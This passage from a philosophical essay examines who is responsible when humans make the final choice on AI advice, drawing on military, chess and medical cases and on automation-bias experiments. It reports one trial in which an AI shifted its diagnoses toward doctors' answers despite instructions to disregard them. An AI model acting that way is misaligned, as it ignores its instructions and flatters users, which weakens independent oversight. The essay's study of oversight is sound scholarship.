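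2. Whoever makes the last choice before an action controls whether it happens.
3. Whoever makes that choice knows, or is in a position to know, what they are choosing.
4. A person who controls an action, and knows or could know what it is, is responsible for it and its results.
5. So the commander is responsible for the plan and its results.

"Responsible" here must mean open to blame if things go badly. If it meant only "accountable", premises 2 and 3 would be unnecessary, because an army can simply announce that whoever signs an order must answer for it.

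The conclusion is also weaker than the test, which identifies a single responsible decision-maker. To support the test, one would have to add that a later choice cancels the responsibility of everyone who chose earlier. This is hard to believe, since a pharmacist who hands over the wrong pills is still to blame even though the patient made the final choice to swallow them.

### The case for the test

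The test is most convincing when the person can really refuse. The machine's plan takes effect only if the commander approves it, and unlike the operator in FIDE's computer rules, she can reject it.

The person who makes the final choice can also explain her decision in a way that the machine can't. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, distinguishes endorsing a machine's judgment from reporting it. A judge who reads out a program's proposed sentence has only reported it. To endorse it, the judge has to consider what it would mean for this defendant and adopt it as their own. Susienka thinks judges and doctors owe people this even when the program is right, because they have duties to the particular defendant or patient.

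Finally, the commander accepted the role knowing that such decisions would fall to her. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the moral burden of using force belongs with the humans who decide when and how to use it. Filler adds that refusing to use AI does not remove this burden if the AI could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. Placing the burden there also has a practical benefit, because a person who will have to answer for an approval has a motive to check before giving it.

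But many people who want a human in the loop attach conditions. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that the human must have an explanation of the system's recommendation to be responsible for the decision. Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, asks for comprehensible proposals and a person who is familiar enough with how the system works. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers need causal influence and sufficient understanding, and designers should make the limits of overseers' responsibility clear so that overseers don't become scapegoats, which some writers call moral crumple zones. A person can have the final choice without meeting any of these conditions.

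### A button held down for five seconds

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson argues against premise 2, about control, by imagining a successor to the Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships against incoming missiles. A Phalanx can fire when an operator approves, or by itself while an operator monitors the conditions. The imagined successor must engage 1,000 targets, all less than 500 metres away, within five seconds. It fires only while the operator holds down a button.

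Although this operator is in the loop, Simpson strongly doubts that she is responsible for the individual strikes in a way that would justify holding her liable for mistakes. He adds that the arrangement could suit a military very well, because having an individual to hold liable protects the institution. He calls this exploitative because she lacks the time and information to make an informed decision.

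The arithmetic supports his claim. The weapon spends an average of five milliseconds on each target. Suppose target 612 is a friendly helicopter. Even if the operator recognised it instantly and lifted her finger within a fifth of a second, the weapon would engage about 40 more targets before it stopped. Letting go would also end the defence against the several hundred remaining targets. She controls whether the weapon fires at all, but not whether it fires at the helicopter. Premise 2 is therefore true of the whole engagement, but not of the strike that someone would want to blame her for.

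Speed is an easy problem to recognise, however, and giving people more time could address it. Simpson's more original argument concerns a commander who has plenty of time and still can't tell whether the advice is good.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Experts normally consider the fifth line too far from the edge for this move. One commentator called it "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, later recalled thinking that humans never play this move because "it's just bad". AlphaGo estimated that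 a human would have played it one time in 10,000.

The position still seemed balanced to some observers for a good while after move 37, but later commentators credited the move with winning the game. Fan Hui came to admire how it connected the stones AlphaGo had already played. Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance", meaning that experts could not see that the move was good even while looking at it, and would probably have rejected it as advice.

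He offers two explanations. AlphaGo had played against itself thousands of times and kept whatever won, including types of move that humans had discarded. It also maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. Human players like a large margin, partly because it is usually, though not always, a good sign that they will win.

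Suppose a similar system advises a headquarters. It recommends sending a tank into a town, where commanders normally send infantry because soldiers on foot can easily destroy tanks among buildings. The system may have good reasons, such as intelligence showing that almost no enemy infantry is nearby and that only a tank is fast and powerful enough to dislodge the enemy from positions blocking a crucial bridge. But the commander may not be able to see these reasons. If she follows her own judgment, she can defend the decision by accepted military standards but may give up a decisive advantage. If she follows the machine, she exposes her soldiers to what looks like a needless risk.

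Her expertise is no help, because the plan is surprising precisely because her expertise tells her to reject it. According to Simpson, she can rely only on what she knows about how reliable the system's recommendations are in general. But establishing that reliability was mainly the job of the people who developed, bought and approved the system. As long as she uses it as they directed, Simpson argues, she is not to blame if the plan goes wrong. She chose the plan, but she was not in a position to know whether it was good, so premise 3 fails.

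### Where the responsibility goes

Simpson concludes that responsibility moves from commanders to the individuals and institutions that authorise autonomous weapons and regulate their use. He thinks someone is always responsible, but sometimes no one is to blame. An army may use a weapon that it knows will occasionally kill the wrong person if the expected good is great enough, just as it may sometimes bomb a valuable target knowing that a civilian will probably die. For autonomous weapons, he adds that the risk to civilians must be lower than an army without them would pose, and as low as technology allows. If an army respects these limits and a machine still mistakes a civilian for a soldier, the death may be a tragedy for which no one is to blame.

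Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach a similar result in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They hold that harms from autonomous machines are either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators, so there is no responsibility gap. Critics might worry that armies will find this kind of view convenient. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapons, objects to any framework that makes accountability gaps inevitable. But Simpson himself says that the commander would ultimately be accountable for the consequences of her decision. An institution can also owe the victim's family an explanation even if nobody did anything wrong.

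His argument about the commander has a weak point, though, because she can often check more than the system's general reliability. She may know that a hospital moved into the town yesterday, or that the tank crews have not slept. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives this as a reason to keep humans in control, since they can notice evidence that the AI is mistaken or working outside its domain. Simpson partly accepts this, since he expects commanders to confirm that the context suits the system. That check is a real decision, and a commander who skips it can be to blame.

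A system's overall reliability may also be the wrong figure to use. Suppose a system made 1,000 recommendations in exercises, and 960 were good. In 950 cases it recommended roughly what the staff would have done anyway, and 940 of those recommendations were good. Of the 50 surprising ones, only 20 were good. The system would be 96% reliable overall but only 40% reliable when it surprised people, which is the only time the commander needs the figure. If the people who certified the system never worked out the lower figure, that is a good reason to blame them, but if they told the commander and she ignored it, she is to blame.

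Simpson also applies his conclusion to unsurprising recommendations, arguing that the authorisers answer for the system's reliability in either case. This does not seem to follow. He excused the commander because she could not judge the surprising plan on its merits, but she can judge an ordinary one. If an officer has good reason to doubt a plan and approves it anyway, as Topalov apparently did with Fritz's pawn move in León, the software's certification does little to excuse the officer.

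*Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) describes an "option-generator model", in which AI supplies options and humans make the decision. This is one way to give the commander more control. In León the roles were nearly reversed, because the players supplied the options. Having several options makes it easier to refuse any one of them. But if the AI supplies three plans and the commander understands only two, she can judge the third no better than if it had been the only one.

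### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

A person who lacks control or knowledge at the last moment may still be responsible if they had both earlier. Philosophers call this tracing. In the standard example, from *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009), Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. He could not avoid the accident at that moment, but he is responsible for it because he could have avoided getting drunk and knew or should have known what that might lead to.

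Tracing also works in chess. Topalov had no time to consult Fritz before his losing king move in the fourth game, so his responsibility for it depended on how he had used his hour. Similarly, a commander who can't assess a particular recommendation may have chosen weeks earlier to rely on the system. Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to "Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence"* that for nearly all so-called autonomous weapons, some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for everything that follows from it.

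Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases that seem well suited to tracing violate the knowledge condition. In his best-known case, Jeff decides at 15 to become a jerk because he thinks girls like jerks. He succeeds so well that, as a middle-aged manager, he lays people off in a despicable way without thinking about it. He seems responsible for how he treats them, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen it. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition or accept that people are responsible less often than they suppose.

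Fischer and Tognazzini reply that the answer depends on how we describe the outcome. Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire these employees on this day, or perhaps that he would ever fire anyone. But he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly, and they think that is enough.

By that standard, an officer who adopts an AI adviser can foresee enough. The officer can't predict which street the tank will enter, but can predict that following the AI's recommendations will eventually kill someone who should not have been killed. But one can predict something similar about almost any weapon, vehicle or medicine. Dan and Jeff had also done something wrong earlier, whereas adopting a carefully tested system need not be wrong. Tracing identifies the choice that someone should answer for, but whether that person deserves blame depends on whether the choice was bad.

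Tracing may also lead to someone other than the commander. If headquarters issued the system and ordered her to use it, she never made the earlier choice to rely on it, and tracing leads to the people Simpson had already named. The tracing reply is therefore an objection to Simpson only if the commander was free to decide whether to rely on the machine.

### Accepting the blame in advance

Perhaps it doesn't matter what the commander could foresee, because she agreed to answer for whatever happened. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, defend this idea for a harder case than Simpson's, a fully autonomous robot that chooses its own goals and can't suffer punishment. They propose that a president or general accept "blank check" responsibility for everything such robots do, as a condition of holding office. A ship's captain already takes the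 blame for officers' acts that the captain didn't cause. If no one will accept responsibility for the robots, they should not be used in war.

This has advantages as a practical rule, because everyone would know in advance whom to hold responsible, and that person would have a strong reason to have the robots tested. Champagne and Tonkens insist that the signer's consent be informed and uncoerced, and they want the signer to receive the praise for good results as well.

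It is less clear that a signature can make someone blameworthy. If a neighbour agrees to go to prison for whatever a stranger does next year, and the stranger robs a bank, the neighbour has accepted the punishment but doesn't deserve it. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate the objection that moral responsibility requires some authorship of the act, and reply that automated war may be a good place to give up that requirement. That seems to turn blameworthiness into something closer to liability, which people can take on by contract.

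Consent also counts for more when people know what they are consenting to. A CCLA substitute sees the games before accepting them, but the general signs before anything has happened.

### Which kind of control matters

The final-choice test relies heavily on the power to refuse. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue, in an influential theory, that a person can be responsible without that power. Fischer (2006) summarises the theory in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishing *regulative control*, the ability to choose and do something else, from *guidance control*, which is guiding the action that actually happens, whether or not there was an alternative.

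The examples philosophers use here can be adapted to chess. Suppose a correspondence server has a hidden fault that would change a player's mind if the player were about to choose anything other than the engine's first choice. A player studies the position for a week, agrees with the engine and enters its move, so the fault never operates. The player could not have chosen anything else, but it still seems to be the player's own move, and a blunder would still be the player's.

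Fischer says guidance control has two requirements. First, the action must come from a mechanism, such as deliberation or habit, that is the person's own. People make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as people whose choices affect the world and who can fairly be praised or blamed. Second, the mechanism must be *moderately reasons-responsive*, which means that a person using it would recognise reasons in a fairly regular way and could react to at least some of them. The test is whether the person would have acted differently if the reasons had been different.

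The test gives different results for people who all had the final choice:

- When Kasparov checked an idea with Fritz, he would presumably have dropped it if the program had found a serious blunder. His choice responded to reasons about the position.
- A player who accepts every engine move may respond only to reasons about the engine. He or she would stop if the engine started losing games, but would not notice a single bad move. The player guides the decision to rely on the engine, and hardly guides the individual moves.
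- Simpson's operator would have held the button down whether target 612 was a missile or a helicopter. Her choice may have responded to the fact that the ship was under attack, but not to anything about that target.

It is therefore better to ask which reasons could have changed the decision than simply whether the person had control, because the person guided the decision only with respect to those reasons. The commander who approves the tank may be responsible for trusting the system and for checking the hospital, but not for a tactical flaw she had no way to detect.

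Accepting advice without thinking is not an excuse in itself. Fischer and Tognazzini point out that even unreflective habits can be reasons-responsive. A doctor who routinely approves a program's prescriptions has guidance control if a prescription for ten times the normal dose would make the doctor stop. Experiments are needed to show whether real people do stop. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that a system can reshape a person's judgment while leaving their formal authority intact.

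Fischer offers guidance control as an account of only the freedom that responsibility requires, and treats knowledge as a separate condition. A commander could weigh every reason available to her, and so have guidance control, but still not know a decisive fact.

### Why chess is the easier case

Nobody had to decide whether to trust AlphaGo when it played Move 37, so the move did not raise the problem Simpson draws from it. The person who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, like FIDE's operator, had no say in where they went. In advanced chess, a human does have to decide whether to trust the machine, but the conditions make the final choice a much better guide to responsibility than it is in war or medicine.

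Opponents in advanced chess have agreed to play against engines, but the people living near the bridge haven't agreed to anything. Medicine is in between. A patient can reject a recommendation that no one can explain and accept a worse chance of recovery, and Simpson thinks that trade-off is the patient's to make. Soldiers consented to serious risks when they enlisted, but they can't renegotiate them before each order. Simpson concludes that if a system is known to achieve the mission at less risk to soldiers and civilians, the commander has a duty to follow it, whether or not its recommendations can be explained. The best reason for holding the commander responsible was that she was free to refuse, and this duty removes that freedom.

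The rules of chess also stay the same from one game to the next, so an engine's record is good evidence of how it will play tomorrow. A military system's record is weaker evidence, because an enemy studies what worked last month and changes tactics and equipment. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning a chess game, but somebody has to decide what a military system should maximise. AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, which was harmless in Go, but it would be harmful for a military system to ignore how many houses were left standing.

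Chess players find out how well they played, because each game ends in a definite result. Edwards could also find the errors in his old games by running them through newer engines. Nobody can refight a battle with the other plan, and Simpson notes that even afterwards it is impossible to know whether the machine's plan was less risky than the human one. Nor can a doctor know how a single patient would have done under a different treatment, although a hospital can compare large groups of patients who were treated differently.

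Simpson moves responsibility from the person who follows the advice to whoever selected and approved the adviser. Correspondence chess players choose and tune their own engines, so they stay responsible either way. A lieutenant or a junior doctor usually works with whatever the institution bought, so Simpson's view would move responsibility away from them.

Chess players argue mostly about credit. If Stellwagen received too much credit for a rook move that his computer found, this did his opponent no harm beyond what the rules already allowed. Simpson's commander would receive neither praise for her victories nor blame for her defeats, and Simpson expects a "post-heroic era" in which nobody admires generals as people admired Napoleon. Losing that praise might be tolerable, but blaming the wrong officer for civilian deaths is much worse, because it punishes someone who could not have prevented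 them and leaves a faulty system in use.

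## Do people use the final choice when a machine advises them?

Researchers usually test whether people with the final choice stop a machine's mistakes by giving them machine advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. The tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking is called automation bias.

### Doctors and planted errors

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors given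 the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The errors clearly mattered, but the trial doesn't show how many doctors believed them. The comparison group had error-free advice on all six cases, and no group worked without AI. A doctor who recognized every planted error would still have had to solve those three cases alone, and would probably have scored lower than a colleague who was given the right answer. Some of the 14 points may therefore be due to the lack of correct advice rather than to trust in the wrong advice.

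*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by comparing the same people with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The false marks changed the inexperienced readers' answers, but nine readers are too few to show much about the effect of experience in general.

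The best-known earlier experiment is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped in both studies, but much less in the mammogram study.

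A hospital would soon stop using a machine that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's errors occurred naturally. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is one in ten wrong predictions, a far lower rate than the mammogram study would suggest, although the pathologists might have got some of the other cases wrong even without the AI.

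Another trial in ordinary practice, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor can accept a wrong suggestion and still write an ordinary note.

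### Cadets, recruiters and lenders

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave a military task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw an identification from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer.

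In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. For wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The cadets also considered the adviser's reliability, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public changed their answers about equally often in both cases. Someone like Simpson's commander may have little besides a system's test record for judging its advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the cadets' better results, but they did not test the effect of training, and they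 surveyed the public three years before the cadets.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment on hiring and lending for the European Commission, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from a biased one. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. In an earlier summary, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they largely ignored the AI's advice. These findings can both be true if the professionals rarely followed the advice, whether or not it was biased.

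People like this often decide against the machine, but they do not protect anyone from its bias. Effective oversight depends on the difference between how often someone accepts good advice and how often they accept bad advice. A lender who accepts 20% of each is no better at telling good advice from bad than one who accepts 80% of each.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also reject a machine's advice when it is correct. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both did so in about 45% of trials, and conclude that this was far more common than following wrong advice.

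That figure is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as rejecting correct advice. If about half the advice was correct, the reported count would also mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe.

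*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises better evidence from a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. On one standard measure, the AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists. Yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was uncertain.

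### Together, or the better one alone

Relying on a machine too much or too little reduces what a person and the machine achieve together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by about 0.23. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

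Two tasks from one experiment, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, suggest why:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People knew enough about the birds to recognise many of the AI's mistakes. They were only slightly better than chance at judging the hotel reviews, and they overruled the AI often enough to lose four points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. This fits the chess results, in which centaurs lost their lead as engines improved.

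Later work mostly confirms the pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23, which might have meant that people were learning to work with AI. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and humans checked only a small part of that work.

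These comparisons count against the assumption that giving a human the final choice makes a decision more accurate than leaving it to a good machine. They concern only accuracy, though, and nobody always knows in advance whether the human or the machine will be better.

### Why people stop checking

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds inconsistent evidence that time pressure makes people defer to a machine, and suggests that its effect may depend on the task. The effort of checking may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as the machine's output becomes harder to verify. A doctor can check a claimed temperature against the chart in a few seconds, but checking a diagnosis may mean working through the whole case again.

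People also become less careful when a machine has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate machine therefore leaves fewer errors for a person to catch, but the person may be more likely to miss each one.

Relying on a machine for years may also erode the skill needed to check it. A radiologist who has hardly read a scan unaided since training still has the authority to overrule the AI, but she is less able to tell when she should. The experiments here can't measure this, because most lasted no more than a few hours.

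Disagreeing with a machine often takes more effort and carries a greater risk of blame than agreeing. Suppose a hospital's software requires a written reason for every override but accepts a recommendation with one click. A busy doctor then has a reason to agree even when she has doubts. If she overrides the machine and the patient dies, she will have to explain why she ignored it, whereas if she agreed, she can point to the recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

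People tend to stay too close to the first answer they see, a bias psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who reads the machine's diagnosis of pneumonia before examining the patient may spend the examination looking for pneumonia. Writing down a diagnosis first at least gives the doctor something to compare with the machine's.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments let officials use an algorithm only if a human oversees its decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the legal scholar Ben Green (2021) examines 41 policies and argues that this condition can make matters worse. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green finds little evidence that people can provide the protection that any of these policies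 rely on.

He also argues that human oversight gives the government a reason to use an algorithm despite concerns about it. When people worry that an algorithm is inaccurate, biased or too rigid, the government answers that a human can override it. If humans override it badly, the original problem remains. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who approved the decision instead of the agency leaders who chose the system.

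Green argues that requiring more overrides would not help. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. If an agency distrusts an algorithm enough to want staff to overrule it regularly, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Green also criticises a Wisconsin court for upholding a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the risk score. There is no reason to use risk scores if they may only inform decisions that judges would have reached anyway.

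The most direct evidence comes from a child protection trial by Grimon and Mills (2025), *Better Together?*, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child being placed in foster care, and they were free to disregard it. They consulted the score in at least 73% of those decisions.

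Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated no more families. The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest the score drew their attention to information it left out, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. That estimate depends on simulations, because no agency could legally let the algorithm decide.

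This refutes the strong claim that people can't use discretion well when an algorithm advises them. But the conditions were unusually good: the workers had information that the algorithm lacked, they discussed each case in groups of about five, and the score was simple. The trial also included no deliberately wrong scores, so it doesn't show whether the workers would have noticed one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. The social workers plausibly met all four, while the inexperienced mammogram readers had little more than the power to change the outcome.

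*Better together*, an article on European AI law, defends oversight for a different reason, that it serves fairness, which the article takes to include accountability and empathy as well as freedom from bias. A family may reasonably want a person to hear its case even if that person is no more accurate than a score. But Green's objection still applies to a rule that merely requires a human, because both the social workers and the mammogram readers would satisfy that rule. He proposes that an agency should have to show in writing that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it may use an algorithm. Grimon and Mills's trial is a good example of the evidence he asks for.

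### Which remedies work

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the results are disappointing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but it cannot show that the explanations caused those gains or helped people spot errors.

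Whether people use the final choice probably depends on whether the machine's explanation makes its advice easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. In one trial, an AI based its reasoning partly on a patient's fever. The doctor noticed that the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, which is not a fever, and told the system.

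Signals of uncertainty have done better in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 doctors with AI training diagnose six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The ratings came from three other language models. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't.

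The result is encouraging, but the doctors may have deferred to the traffic light instead of checking ChatGPT more carefully. Also, other models are likely to detect an error that a researcher inserted by hand, but less likely to detect one they would make themselves. If they missed it, the light would be green for a wrong diagnosis.

Requiring people to make a first judgment before they see the advice directly counters anchoring, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. But it may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 doctors in the United States see an AI's analysis either before or after giving their own answers. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The AI alone averaged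 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI was usually right, so being drawn towards its answers mostly helped. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

It did reveal an unexpected problem with having doctors answer first. When they pasted their answers into the system, the AI shifted its own answers towards theirs, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A second opinion that copies the first adds little, so the AI should also commit to an answer before it sees the doctor's.

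### Agreement and control

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. This is more useful than counting how often someone agrees. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. A doctor who never checks its advice will agree 100 times, while one who checks every case, catches three of the five errors and never rejects good advice will agree 97 times. In a random sample of 20 of these cases, the careful doctor has a better than even chance of agreeing every time, just as the careless one would. To tell them apart, an auditor has to look at the five cases in which the AI was wrong, where the careless doctor agreed every time and the careful one agreed twice.

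A person who switches to the machine's answer may have checked it first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was trust in the AI. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the human agrees with the machine too often, which would penalise careful doctors whose machine is usually right.

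These experiments show that the power to refuse a machine's advice is a poor guide to how much control a person has, and so to whether they meet the control condition. Every participant had that power. Planting an error in the advice is close to running Fischer's test of whether different reasons would have changed the decision. The very experienced readers of aneurysm scans passed, since the false marks did not change how often they rated a scan as unremarkable. The inexperienced readers often failed on the same scans.

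If most trained people in the same position would have missed an error, it is hard to blame one doctor for missing it. A hospital that knew about this error rate could have foreseen the mistake. But a group's error rate can't settle how much an individual is to blame. A radiologist who glanced at the scan for two seconds is more to blame than one who studied it for ten minutes and reached the same wrong answer, and a record of only the AI's suggestion and the final rating would look the same for both.

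## Does intending the result make a person responsible when the machine makes the choices?

Under the intention test, whoever intends the result and uses the machine to reach it is responsible. The doctors who accepted a planted error are a hard case because they presumably wanted the right diagnosis. If "the result" means what actually happened, they did not intend it, and the test does not make them responsible for a wrong diagnosis. If it means what they were aiming at, they did intend it and used ChatGPT to reach it, so they are responsible for the diagnosis whether it is right or wrong.

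Advanced chess needs the second meaning. Topalov did not intend to lose the second game in León, but by convention that loss is his, just as the win in the first game is. On this reading, the test identifies whose project the game was. Whether that person deserves blame for how it went is a separate question.

### Does the engine intend to win too?

The convention rests on the assumption that only the human intends to win. But an engine's moves also tend towards winning, and players talk about what an engine "wants", a word that can mean several different things.

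A person who intends to win has decided to try to win and plans around that. Topalov could have aimed for a draw instead, if half a point had been enough for him, and he could have explained why. A machine can have a goal in a weaker sense, because engineers built it in. AlphaGo, for example, could not decide to play for a large margin instead of the most probable win. People at DeepMind chose the goal that explains its moves.

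It can also be useful to describe something *as if* it had a goal, whatever is going on inside it. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, illustrates this with three stances an opponent could take to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent would use the laws of nature to trace electrical inputs through the machine. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts, and people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as when a machine is not plugged in. From the design stance, the opponent would assume the computer works as designed and follow its program step by step. From the intentional stance, the opponent would assume the computer has certain information and certain goals, such as checkmate, and work out the most rational move.

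Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human. He admitted that such predictions fail when the design has a weakness. Mission Control, for example, did not find the most rational defence against Carlin in 2007, as this approach would have predicted. Someone who knew about its limited search horizon could have predicted the failure from the design stance.

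None of this makes an engine a candidate for blame. Dennett claims only that an opponent can predict the computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it is conscious or a moral agent. Adopting this stance is a practical choice, and an opponent can refuse and "accept its checkmates". A footnote distinguishes his technical term "Intentional", with a capital I, from intentional action.

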